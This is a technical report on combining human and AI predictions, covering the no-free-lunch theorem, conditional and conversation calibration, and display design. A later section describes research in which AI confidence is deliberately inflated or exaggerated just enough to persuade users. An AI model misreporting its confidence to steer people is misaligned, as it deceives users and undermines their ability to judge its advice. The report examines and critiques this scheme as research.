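A doctor with no record of outcomes to learn from might combine her own probability with the software's by a fixed rule, such as averaging the two or trusting whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any such rule can be less accurate than either she or the software would be alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

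In this setting, each party gives a calibrated probability that Y = 1. The aim is to be right as often as possible, so the threshold for answering yes is 0.5. A collaboration strategy is any function that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no. A strategy is *reliable* if, in every possible problem with calibrated parties, it is right at least as often as the least accurate party. It is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same party's answer, except when that party's probability is exactly 0.5 or another party is certain. The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

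Reliability is a low standard because it only requires a team to do at least as well as its weaker member. Complementarity requires the team to do better than its stronger member.

### Twenty cases

An invented set of 20 patients shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Doctor's probability | Software's probability | Patients | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
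| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12 | 12 |

The doctor gives five patients a 0.4 chance of infection, and two of them are infected. She gives another 15 a 0.8 chance, and 12 of them are infected. She is therefore calibrated, and since the table is symmetrical, the software is too.

| Rule | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Follow the doctor | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Follow the software | 15 of 20 (75%) |
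| Average the two probabilities | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Trust the more confident party | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Answer yes only if both lean to yes | 18 of 20 (90%) |

When the two disagree, their average is 0.6, and 0.8 is further from 0.5 than 0.4 is. Both 60% rules therefore give a yes for all six of these patients, none of whom is infected.

The rule with 90% accuracy is no safer. Suppose that in another clinic, three patients at (0.2, 0.6) and three at (0.6, 0.2) are all infected, while two at (0.6, 0.6) and 12 at (0.2, 0.2) are not. Both parties are again calibrated and 75% accurate, but answering yes only if both lean towards yes is now right for 12 of the 20 patients, or 60%.

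Averaging fails here only if we judge it by the decisions it leads to. Peng and colleagues note that averaging is reliable when the measure is squared error, because the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. Among the first 20 patients, the mean squared error is 0.18 for each party and 0.168 for their average, so the average is the better forecast by this measure, although it leads to more wrong decisions.

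### Why every fixed rule fails somewhere

The proof builds a problem around a pair of probabilities at which the rule overrules one of the parties. Averaging overrules the doctor at (0.4, 0.8), so take 17 patients:

- three at (0.4, 0.8), none infected;
- two at (0.4, 1), both infected;
- 12 at (1, 0.8), all infected.

The doctor and the software are both calibrated here. The doctor gets 15 patients right and the software gets 14. Averaging the two judgments gets the first three wrong, so it can get at most 14 right.

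Averaging also overrules the software at (0.8, 0.4). If we add 17 patients with the doctor's and the software's probabilities swapped, the software is right 15 times on these patients, the doctor 14 times and averaging at most 14 times. Over all 34 patients, averaging does worse than either alone, since the doctor and the software are each right 29 times and averaging is right at most 28 times.

Any rule that does not always follow the same party must overrule the doctor at some pair and the software at some pair. The same construction then works, with numbers of patients that depend on the probabilities at those pairs. (Ties at 0.5 need a separate argument.)

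The theorem covers only deterministic rules. Tossing a coin to choose between the doctor's answer and the software's is reliable, because its accuracy is halfway between theirs. But it can never be more accurate than the better of the two, so it cannot achieve complementarity.

### The exception for certainty

If the software is calibrated, every patient for whom it displays 1 is infected, whatever the doctor thinks. The doctor can follow the software when it displays 0 or 1 and make all other decisions herself. This can only improve her accuracy. Peng and colleagues suggest it as a model of collaboration in which one party has the main responsibility and the other only corrects obvious errors.

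Even when the software is very confident, a doctor can go wrong by following it whenever she has doubts. Suppose it displays 0.95 confidence that each of 100 patients is infected, and five of them are not. The doctor may have doubts about exactly those five, in which case she would be wrong every time she followed the software because of her doubts.

The exception is hard to use because no amount of data can establish certainty. Even if the software has displayed 1 for 300 patients and all of them were infected, an error rate of up to about 1% is still plausible.

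### How the two impossibility results differ

The theorem resembles the 2023 result that calibration can make every monotone rule suboptimal, but the order of the claims is reversed:

- Peng and colleagues: for every rule that does not in effect always follow one party, there is a problem in which it does worse than the least accurate party.
- Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez: there is a problem in which every monotone rule does worse than the best rule that uses both confidences.

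The first set of 20 patients illustrates both. Averaging gets only 60% right, but a doctor who knew the table could switch to a monotone rule that gets 90% right, so the problem with averaging is that she lacks information about the clinic. No monotone rule gets more than 90% right, however much she knows. To get 100%, she would have to answer yes when the two probabilities agree and no when they differ, which is not monotone because it treats patients at (0.4, 0.4) but not at (0.4, 0.8).

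The best monotone rule never does worse than either party alone, but a fixed rule can do worse than both. The no-free-lunch theorem is therefore a better candidate explanation for why people with AI assistance often do worse than the AI alone, and it applies even to people who make no psychological errors.

The theorem is still only a candidate explanation. It shows that every rule has a bad case, but it doesn't show that bad cases are common. The pooled experiments described at the start of the report also compared each team with its better member, so a team that performed somewhere between its two members would fit those results even without the theorem.

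### Independence, overlap and joint data

Many methods of combining judgments do work, from jury votes to machine-learning algorithms that merge hundreds of weak models. Peng and colleagues find that these methods rely either on independent judgments or on knowledge of how the judgments and the outcome are related, neither of which the theorem assumes.

Bayes' rule would combine the doctor's and the software's probabilities correctly if they were independent among infected patients and among uninfected ones. With 14 of the 20 patients infected, it would combine the doctor's 0.4 and the software's 0.8 into 0.53. But the two judgments are not independent in this clinic, so a doctor who relied on that result would answer yes for every patient with this pair of probabilities and be wrong each time.

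*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake by treating the AI's advice as independent even though it partly rests on evidence they have already used. If the overlap is small, they still gain from the advice. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one helps. If it is large, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

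*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that above a critical correlation between human and AI errors, no method of combining their judgments achieves complementarity. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on several forecasting benchmarks. A low correlation is not enough, because it also matters whether anyone knows which party to believe when they disagree. The doctor and the software each make five errors on the 20 patients and share only two, yet averaging still fails.

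Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require data on predictions and outcomes together. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, show that less data can be enough. They assume the decision-maker knows how often each combination of forecasts occurs, but not the outcomes.

In their example, one forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest. Another gives 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. If both are calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of the days in each of the first and last thirds, and never in the middle third. Someone who prepares for rain only when its probability is above one half can therefore decide when to prepare without any weather records.

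More generally, Guo and colleagues choose the rule that performs best in the worst case that calibration allows. This rule always does at least as well as the best single forecaster. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to it because the rule changes with the pattern of forecasts instead of being fixed in advance.

But the gain can be zero. For the 20 patients, calibration and the number of patients at each pair of confidence levels show only that between zero and four of the six disputed patients are infected, so no rule can guarantee more than the 75% that each party achieves alone. Reaching 90% or 100% requires someone to record outcomes.

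### Collaboration inside the AI's number

For conditional calibration, a developer could use such records to correct the software's displayed probability according to the one the doctor states. When she states 0.8, a displayed 0.8 becomes 1 and a displayed 0.4 becomes 0. When she states 0.4, a displayed 0.8 becomes 0 and a displayed 0.4 becomes 1. The corrected values are extreme only because each group in this small example is entirely infected or entirely healthy. Following the corrected display gives the right decision for all 20 patients.

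Always following the displayed number is non-collaborative by Peng and colleagues' definition, so the theorem allows it to be reliable. Because the number already takes the doctor's judgment into account, following it is at least as accurate as following her. If the correction never maps different original values to the same number, following the number is also at least as accurate as following the original software.

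The calibration of the combined judgment depends on how much information the human enters. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study systems in which the person enters only an answer. They model this answer as a random draw from her underlying probabilities, and prove that even the best combination of it with the AI's probabilities remains calibrated for the AI's groups of cases but generally not for hers. For example, a doctor who is 60% sure about one patient and 90% sure about another may answer yes for both, and the system then cannot distinguish her two levels of confidence.

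Nalisnick and colleagues also examine systems that assign each case to either the person or the AI. These systems don't combine probabilities, but they must identify which cases the person handles better and which the AI does. They may never fully learn to do this if the person relies on information unavailable to the system.

### Cases the algorithm cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start from cases that the algorithm cannot tell apart. If two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can tell which of them has a collapsed lung, she must know something that isn't in the images. Identical X-rays are very rare, so Alur and colleagues look for groups of patients who are alike for the purposes of prediction.

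They first choose a class of models that a hospital could realistically use. A group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where X is the patient's record. Within such a group, no model's predictions vary much with the outcome. The method then has four steps:

1. Use multicalibration to divide the possible records into indistinguishable groups.
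2. Collect the human predictions and outcomes for past cases in each group.
3. Fit a separate simple regression in each group that predicts the outcome from the human's prediction.
4. For a new case, find its group from the record and apply that group's regression to the human's prediction.

Suppose the software's two displayed values capture everything the available models could learn about the 20 patients. For the 15 at 0.8, the regression predicts infection when the doctor's confidence is 0.8 and no infection when it is 0.4. For the five at 0.4, it predicts the opposite. The result matches that of conditional calibration, although this method starts from groups of patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart rather than from levels of human confidence.

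The guarantee compares the regression with every model in the class. In each group, where Ŷ is the human's prediction,

error of the regression + 4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of f + 2α,

with both errors measured as mean squared error. The term 2α appears because a model that hardly varies with the outcome can be only slightly better than a constant prediction. The covariance term is the least that the human's prediction can add. If her prediction has no linear relation to the outcome in some group, the regression ignores it there.

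For the 15 patients at 0.8, the covariance is 0.064, which guarantees an improvement of 0.016 over a constant prediction, but the actual improvement is 0.16. The bound is low because it allows for human predictions anywhere from 0 to 1, while the doctor uses only 0.4 and 0.8.

Alur and colleagues found that, on real chest X-rays, algorithms were often better than radiologists on average, but human judgment could improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients. Their method identifies these patients in advance, so a hospital would not need a human prediction for the others, whereas conditional calibration requires the doctor's confidence in every case.

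*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient and could use a standard risk score with nine inputs. Grouping 2,893 of the patients by identical inputs produced 669 groups, most with only a few patients. Grouping them by indistinguishability with respect to small decision trees reduced this to seven groups that were large enough to study.

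The doctors' decisions contained information about the risk of serious complications that neither the score nor the trees captured. This is good evidence that the doctors added something to those models, but weaker evidence that they had information missing from the records, because the same information might be extracted from the records with a more complex model than a small tree.

### Conversation calibration

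Alur and colleagues treat the human's prediction as fixed. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), both parties revise their predictions in a conversation that consists only of numbers:

1. A case arrives. The doctor and the software each have their own information about it.
2. The software displays a probability.
3. The doctor replies with hers, which may take the software's into account.
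4. If the two differ by less than a tolerance ε, the conversation ends. Otherwise the software displays a revised probability, and they continue to take turns until they agree.
5. Both learn the outcome before the next case.

The software is conversation-calibrated if its number is right on average given that number and the doctor's latest one. For every round k in which it displays a probability,

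P(Y = 1 | software displays v in round k, doctor gave v′ in round k − 1) = v.

The doctor must meet the same condition in her own rounds. The formal definition uses averages over a sequence of cases, assumes nothing about how the cases arise, allows small errors, and groups similar values of the other party's number. Each party only has to be correct given the last two numbers, not the whole conversation so far. This keeps the number of groups small enough for an algorithm to handle.

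If the doctor goes first and the software's reply ends the conversation, the software's half of the condition is conditional calibration. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any existing model approximately meet its half, whatever the doctor does, but whether the doctor's half is met depends on her.

If both are conversation-calibrated, then with enough cases they agree to within ε on all but a share δ of them, after at most

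2/(ε²δ)

rounds. Each further round that at least a share δ of cases reach lowers the mean squared error by at least about ε²δ/2.

The proof uses the fact that a disagreement reveals an error. Suppose the software displays 0.5 and the doctor replies 0.8. If she is conversation-calibrated, 80% of such patients are infected, so replacing 0.5 with 0.8 reduces their mean squared error by 0.3² = 0.09. In general, a reply that differs from the previous prediction by at least ε reduces the error by at least ε². Since the error can't fall below zero, conversations with large disagreements can't last long.

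The limits are too high to be practical. For agreement to within 0.1 on 90% of cases, the limit is 2,000 rounds per case. The software's algorithm may need on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, which is a billion before constant factors. These are worst-case bounds, and a real conversation could be much shorter. In the 20-patient example, a doctor who knew the table would reply 0 or 1 to the software's first number, and the software could adopt her answer.

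In another version of the protocol, the doctor doesn't have to give probabilities. Each party proposes the action it considers best, and they stop when each considers the other's proposal nearly as good as its own. The upper bound on the number of rounds then grows only with 1/(εδ).

### Agreement is not the same as shared knowledge

A doctor can satisfy conversation calibration by repeating whatever the software displays. If she replies 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.4, her replies are calibrated and the conversation ends at once, but her own knowledge doesn't affect the prediction. The accuracy guarantee does not prevent this, because it treats her first reply as her opening prediction, even though she gives it after seeing the software's number. If she predicts better than the software on her own, the agreed prediction would be worse than her unaided one.

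*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta et al., 2025) addresses this with a stronger condition called "no conversation swap regret". Among cases with the same pair of latest numbers, each party's predictions must have a squared error no higher than that of any model in a chosen class that uses the party's own information. In the example of the 20 patients, suppose this class includes the doctor's original judgment and simple corrections of it. She could not then meet the condition by repeating the software's number, because her original judgment separates the infected patients from the others among those with the same displayed value.

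Even two perfect reasoners can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose the doctor sees the result of one fair coin flip, the software sees another, and both must predict whether the two match. Each gives a probability of 0.5, so they agree immediately, although their combined information would determine the answer. The 2025 paper therefore adds the condition that whenever some model using both parties' information beats a constant prediction, some model using only one party's information must also beat it, at least slightly. The coin example violates this condition. When the condition holds, the final predictions are about as accurate as those of the best model in a chosen class that uses all the information, even though neither party sees the other's information.

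*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) points out that parties who keep exchanging messages after they first agree can start to disagree again. It studies the point after which further messages no longer change the parties' preferred action.

It also matters here whether the agents exchange probabilities or actions. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a task in which two agents hold alternate links in a chain of evidence, and each link is useful only with the earlier ones. When the agents exchange exact probabilities, each message reveals one more link. Proposed actions reveal only the first link, and in one version with three links the agents make the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

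Shi and colleagues then had language models solve mazes together, with each model seeing a different view of the maze. When the models stated probabilities in words, the results were often no better than when they only proposed actions. Correcting the probabilities to account for the previous message consistently improved the results. This supports calibrating one party's probability given the other's, but people may not revise their probabilities the way language models do.

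### What each method asks for and promises

| | Conditional calibration | Indistinguishability method | Conversation calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The AI's displayed number | The final prediction, which an algorithm calculates from the human's | Both parties' numbers, round by round |
| Data needed | Past cases with the human's confidence, the AI's original probability and the outcome | Past cases with the record, the human's prediction and the outcome | The outcome of each case after the conversation, over many cases |
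| What the human must do | State her confidence as she did in the past cases | Make predictions as she did in the past cases | Keep her own replies calibrated given the AI's latest number |
| Promise | Comparing the display with the threshold is the best rule for the two confidences | About as low a squared error as any model in the class, and lower where the human's prediction is informative enough | Agreement on most cases, with no more squared error than either opening prediction |

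For a hospital, the row about the human probably matters most. The first two methods work with a badly calibrated doctor as long as her errors are stable, but conversation calibration requires her to correct some of them herself. Collina and colleagues point out that this requires much less of her than perfect Bayesian reasoning would, but a doctor who habitually underweights the software's number would still fail the condition.

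The guarantees also differ in what they imply for decisions. Lower squared error can come with worse decisions, as happened with averaging for the 20 patients, so the regression guarantee alone does not show that a doctor with a particular threshold will decide better. With exact conversation calibration, each reply is correct given the number before it, so acting on the latest reply is at least as good, at any threshold, as acting on the previous one.

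## Conditional calibration compared with deliberately misreported confidence

A developer could display a less accurate AI confidence value because people make better use of it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* and call the result "human-calibrated AI". The name resembles human-aligned calibration, but here the developer deliberately moves the displayed confidence away from the calibrated value.

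### A model of how people take advice

The experiments used the same slider and the four tasks described earlier (paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes). The "AI" was again an average of earlier participants' answers.

Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted two small neural networks to 7,871 responses from 246 people. One predicts whether a person will change their answer, which happened about half the time. The other predicts how large the change will be if they do. Both use the person's first answer, the confidence of the advice, whether the advice agrees with that answer, and details such as age and education.

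They then looked for the display that would give these simulated people the most accurate final answers. If b is the AI's probability and A = ln(b/(1 − b)) is its log odds, the software displays

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) · (α|A| + β))),

where neither α nor β can be negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the software displays b itself. A higher α stretches differences in confidence, and β adds a fixed push away from 0.5. With α = β = 1, for example, 0.65 becomes 0.83 and 0.40 becomes 0.20. The AI's preferred answer never changes. The fitted β was large, so even advice barely above 0.5 looked fairly confident on the screen.

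### What people did with inflated confidence

For each task, 50 Americans were randomly assigned to see either the original or the inflated advice. The inflated advice improved accuracy on nearly all tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues then used the same transformation, without refitting it, with 50 people in the UK on each of two tasks. Their final accuracy with inflated advice was 8.5 percentage points higher on art and 1.7 points higher on cities. The improvement was statistically significant for the two countries combined (p = 0.009).

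The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Only about 25 people in the UK saw each version of each task, and each person answered 32 questions, so a difference of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. Another test on art with 100 Americans included two displays that showed the AI's preferred answer at a fixed strength, either halfway or almost all the way to the end of the slider.

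| Display | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain in points | Gain, equal weight for each range of first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 10.2 | 19.0 |
| Inflated | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 12.8 | 28.5 |
| Fixed, halfway | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| Fixed, near the end | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 11.2 | 29.1 |

The last column adjusts for differences between the groups by sorting the responses into 21 ranges of first answer and averaging over the ranges. The adjusted advantage of inflated over original advice is 9.5 points, compared with only 2.6 points in the simple averages. The adjusted figure gives rare first answers as much weight as common ones, so it does not measure how much an average user would gain.

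People had good reason to follow this advice more, because it was right on 90% of the art questions and 87% of the cities questions, while people alone were right on 64% and 71%. Inflating the advice's confidence helped less on sarcasm and census, where the advice was right 78% of the time. In simulations, the benefit of inflation fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

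The original advice may also have been underconfident, since averaging many people's answers tends to pull the result towards the middle of the scale. Its average calibration error was 7.4 percentage points, and Vodrahalli and colleagues consider it roughly calibrated. If the error was mostly underconfidence, some of the inflation may have made the displayed confidence more accurate.

On the ethical question, they acknowledge that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user" and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. In their discussion, they are less cautious and argue that the approach could be deployed if the developer had an accurate model of human behaviour.

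### Two different faults

Inflating the displayed confidence corrects for people's tendency to underuse advice, whereas conditional calibration corrects a number that is wrong given the user's own confidence. Suppose a doctor averages her own probability with the displayed one and acts if the result is above 0.5. If hers is 0.30 and the software's is 0.65, the average is 0.475 and she does not act. If the software instead displays an inflated 0.83, the average is about 0.57 and she acts.

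Whether inflation improves her decision depends on how many patients with this pair of confidence values have the infection. If 65% do, her doubts add no information, and the inflated display of 0.83 leads her to the right decision. If only 35% do, she was right not to act, and the same display leads her to the wrong decision.

A conditionally calibrated display would show 0.65 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. But in the first case the doctor would still underuse the displayed number, averaging it with her own 0.30 and wrongly deciding not to act. If the display inflated the number instead, she could not tell from it when her doubts are justified.

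The two methods assume different things about users. To inflate confidence, the developer must predict how far people will move towards displayed values, including exaggerated ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues used one transformation for everybody, so someone who already follows advice closely sees the same inflated confidence as someone who ignores it. Conditional calibration requires the user's stated confidence to keep the same relation to outcomes, but the developer does not need to predict her reaction. She still has to take the displayed confidence at face value to make the best decisions.

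### Stakes and learning

An inflated display is no longer a true probability, which matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In the antibiotic example, inflation with α = β = 1 turns the displayed 0.40 and 0.10 into 0.20 and 0.04. Both are below the threshold of 0.25, so a doctor who follows the display prescribes to nobody and loses the whole gain of 600 points.

This transformation pushes every value away from 0.5, which is the right decision threshold only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a developer could fit the parameters to cases where one mistake is worse than the other. But each fitted display would suit only the stakes it was fitted for, while a conditionally calibrated probability works with any threshold.

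The advantage of inflation may also disappear as users learn. Participants in the 2022 study received no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover that the advice was exaggerated. With feedback, a doctor might notice that only 65% of patients displayed at 0.83 have the infection, and start reading 0.83 as 0.65. If the developer told her α and β, she could work this out immediately by taking the log odds of the displayed value, moving them β closer to zero and dividing by α. (This works for any α above zero. At zero, all values on the same side of 0.5 merge.)

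Once she undoes the distortion, she again averages 0.65 with her own 0.30 and does not act. Real users might not correct fully, but participants in *Learning to Trust* did learn to adjust for an overconfident AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated users as static and that people may adapt to a modified AI.

A user who checks conditionally calibrated confidence values against outcomes finds that they match the observed frequencies at every level of her own confidence. This gives her a reason to follow the displayed value instead of averaging it with her own. Learning therefore makes the correction more effective, as long as it does not change how she states her confidence.

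### Why relabelling cannot raise the limit

A strictly increasing distortion preserves the order of the displayed values, so it does not change alignment. It also does not change the set of monotone rules, so the best accuracy that a user with monotone reliance can reach stays the same. In the three-level example, this limit is 0.70 under any strictly increasing relabelling of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8.

Relabelling can still change which monotone rule a particular user follows. For example, the doctor from earlier, who averages the displayed confidence with her own probability (0.2, 0.5 or 0.6), might act if the average is above 0.5.

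| Display | Values shown | Accuracy of the averaging doctor | Best accuracy of any monotone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Inflated with α = β = 1 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Two lower values raised | 0.45, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Conditionally calibrated | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the original display, she acts only when her confidence is high and the software shows 0.5 or 0.8. Inflating the displayed confidence does not change her decisions. Raising the two lower values by 0.05 leads her to follow the best monotone rule, so a small misreport designed for her habits can be very effective. But exceeding 0.70 requires a display that uses her confidence.

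### Does misalignment explain the 2022 result?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez write that the 2022 finding lacked a theoretical explanation, and present their work as an attempt to provide one. But the 2022 experiments compared two displays of the same advice in the same order. Both displays had the same alignment with people's confidence, so the theory gives them the same limit and cannot explain why people did better with one of them.

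The measured alignment error could still differ between the two displays, because inflating the AI's confidence values would move many of them into other intervals. That difference would come from the measurement, since the underlying relation has not changed.

The pattern across tasks also fits poorly with the idea that inflating confidence works by compensating for misalignment. The gains were largest on art and cities, the best-aligned tasks in the 2023 reanalysis. Compensation would have produced the largest gains on census, the worst-aligned task, and on sarcasm. Art and cities also had the most accurate advice, so we would expect the largest gains there if people were making too little use of good advice.

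The alignment theory is at best a partial explanation. Under the theory, a user may be following a poor monotone rule, and a distorted display may happen to move her to a better one. But unlike a model of how people weigh advice, the theory does not predict that exaggerating confidence will do this.

### Advice that depends on the first answer

Vodrahalli and colleagues also consider an idealised case closer to conditional calibration, because the displayed advice depends on the user's first answer. The user either keeps that answer or adopts the displayed probability exactly, and the designer knows which she will do. In one version, she adopts the advice only if the AI's confidence in its answer exceeds her confidence in hers by more than 0.1.

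Suppose she gives a 0.70 chance of infection, but the true chance given both her answer and the AI's is 0.25. If the software displays 0.25, its confidence in "no infection" is 75%, too low to persuade her. If it displays 0.19, its confidence appears to be 81%, and she adopts its number. Her final probability is slightly too low, but much closer to the true chance than 0.70. Its expected log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens, falls from 0.99 to 0.57.

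Exaggeration sometimes raises the expected loss. If the true chance were 0.45, displaying 0.19 would raise the loss from 0.82 to 0.86, so the software should not change its advice. In general, the best change to consider is the smallest one that would persuade the user, and the software should make it only if it lowers the expected loss.

The software uses the user's first answer only to predict how she will react, whereas conditional calibration uses it to improve the estimate of the outcome. The paper's formula uses two probabilities for the same case. If she keeps her answer, it uses the outcome's frequency given that answer, and if she adopts the AI's advice, it uses the frequency given that advice. In the three-level example, these would be 0.6 and 0.5 for patients with high human confidence and an AI value of 0.5, although their true infection rate is 0.2. A developer who wanted to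 persuade users in the right direction would first have to find that true rate.

### Merging values without deception

Designers can also influence decisions by reporting the AI's confidence less precisely, without misreporting it. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing the AI's score with a few categories, such as "above 50%" and "below 50%", and telling users how the categories work. "Calibrated" here means that the designer chooses the cutoffs to improve decisions, not that a displayed probability matches observed frequencies.

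This can help the doctor whose own probability is 0.30. She averages her probability with the software's, so she rejected advice at 0.65 but would accept it at 0.95. If the two values are equally common and the software reports both as "above 50%", the message implies an average probability of 0.80. Averaging that with her own 0.30 gives 0.55, so she acts in both cases. Her decisions are the same as with inflated confidence, but the message is true. She cannot undo it as she could a strictly increasing distortion, because she cannot tell which value is behind the message.

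Dreyfuss and Hoong prove three main results, under assumptions about how users revise their beliefs:

- If users combine the information by Bayes' rule, the software should show the full score.
- If they do not, and the designer knows the user's own assessment of the case, the best display is a two-category message with a dividing line fitted to that assessment.
- If the designer does not know it, the best single dividing line is approximately the threshold that would be right for someone who had only the AI's score. This requires that small shifts in the line hardly change who follows the message, and that those who follow it are fairly typical.

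The theory also assumes that the outcome becomes more likely as either the human's or the AI's assessment rises, which is essentially perfect alignment. It therefore offers a remedy for people who misuse well-ordered information, but can do less about information in the wrong order. If the software in the three-level example merges 0.5 and 0.8 into a calibrated 0.6, the averaging doctor's accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.60. But merging neighbouring values cannot raise the limit of 0.70, because every monotone rule for the merged display is also monotone for the original.

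Dreyfuss and Hoong tested coarsening with 149 loan specialists. Each specialist decided on 50 real loan applications, ten with each of five displays. The AI had all the information the specialists saw, and their judgments added nothing to its score.

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

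Correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus, so the theory recommended a dividing line of 50%. This was also the only dividing line that worked better than showing the full probability, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it. However, always following the AI at 50% would have been right in 82% of cases, well above what people achieved with even the best display. This is good evidence that coarsening can reduce underuse, but little evidence of how it affects users with valuable private information, whom a simpler message might lead to abandon a correct judgment.

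Dreyfuss and Hoong report that a concurrent fact-checking study by Agarwal and co-authors, conducted with online participants, found no benefit from coarsening over full disclosure. The best dividing line may also differ between people. A model fitted to the loan decisions predicted that choosing among the three lines for each specialist would add a further 2.5 points. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a second experiment that adapts the display to individual underwriters in this way.

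The fixed-strength displays in the 2022 study similarly merged all values on each side of 0.5, but did not show the true average. On the art task, participants were about as accurate after advice with these displays as with the inflated display. A clear recommendation may therefore have mattered more to participants than the exact degree of confidence.

### Combining the remedies

Conditional calibration and coarsening work well together if the developer corrects the number before coarsening it. The user then only needs to know whether the number is above or below her threshold c, so the display can show just "above c" or "below c". However, the developer has to know c, and the coarse message is less useful to a doctor who later gets new information, such as a throat swab result, because she cannot calculate a new probability from "below 25%".

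A developer could also correct the AI's stated confidence and then inflate it for people who underuse advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly describe calibrating an uncalibrated AI before distorting its confidence. The order matters because calibrating last would undo the distortion by replacing the distorted values with observed frequencies.

In this combination, the displayed confidence is again no longer a true probability, so the user can no longer compare it with her own threshold. If people's confidence moves towards the AI's, as Li and colleagues found, exaggerating the display could also make the underlying correction out of date.

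Exaggeration is also limited because the displayed confidence cannot exceed 1. With a threshold of 0.75, the averaging doctor treated nobody even when the corrected display showed 0.8. Displaying 1 instead would raise her average to 0.75 when her confidence is medium and to 0.80 when it is high. She would then treat the high-confidence patients but not the medium-confidence ones, although both groups have an infection rate of 80%. A note that the displayed number already includes her assessment would give her a reason to treat both groups, and the number could remain accurate.
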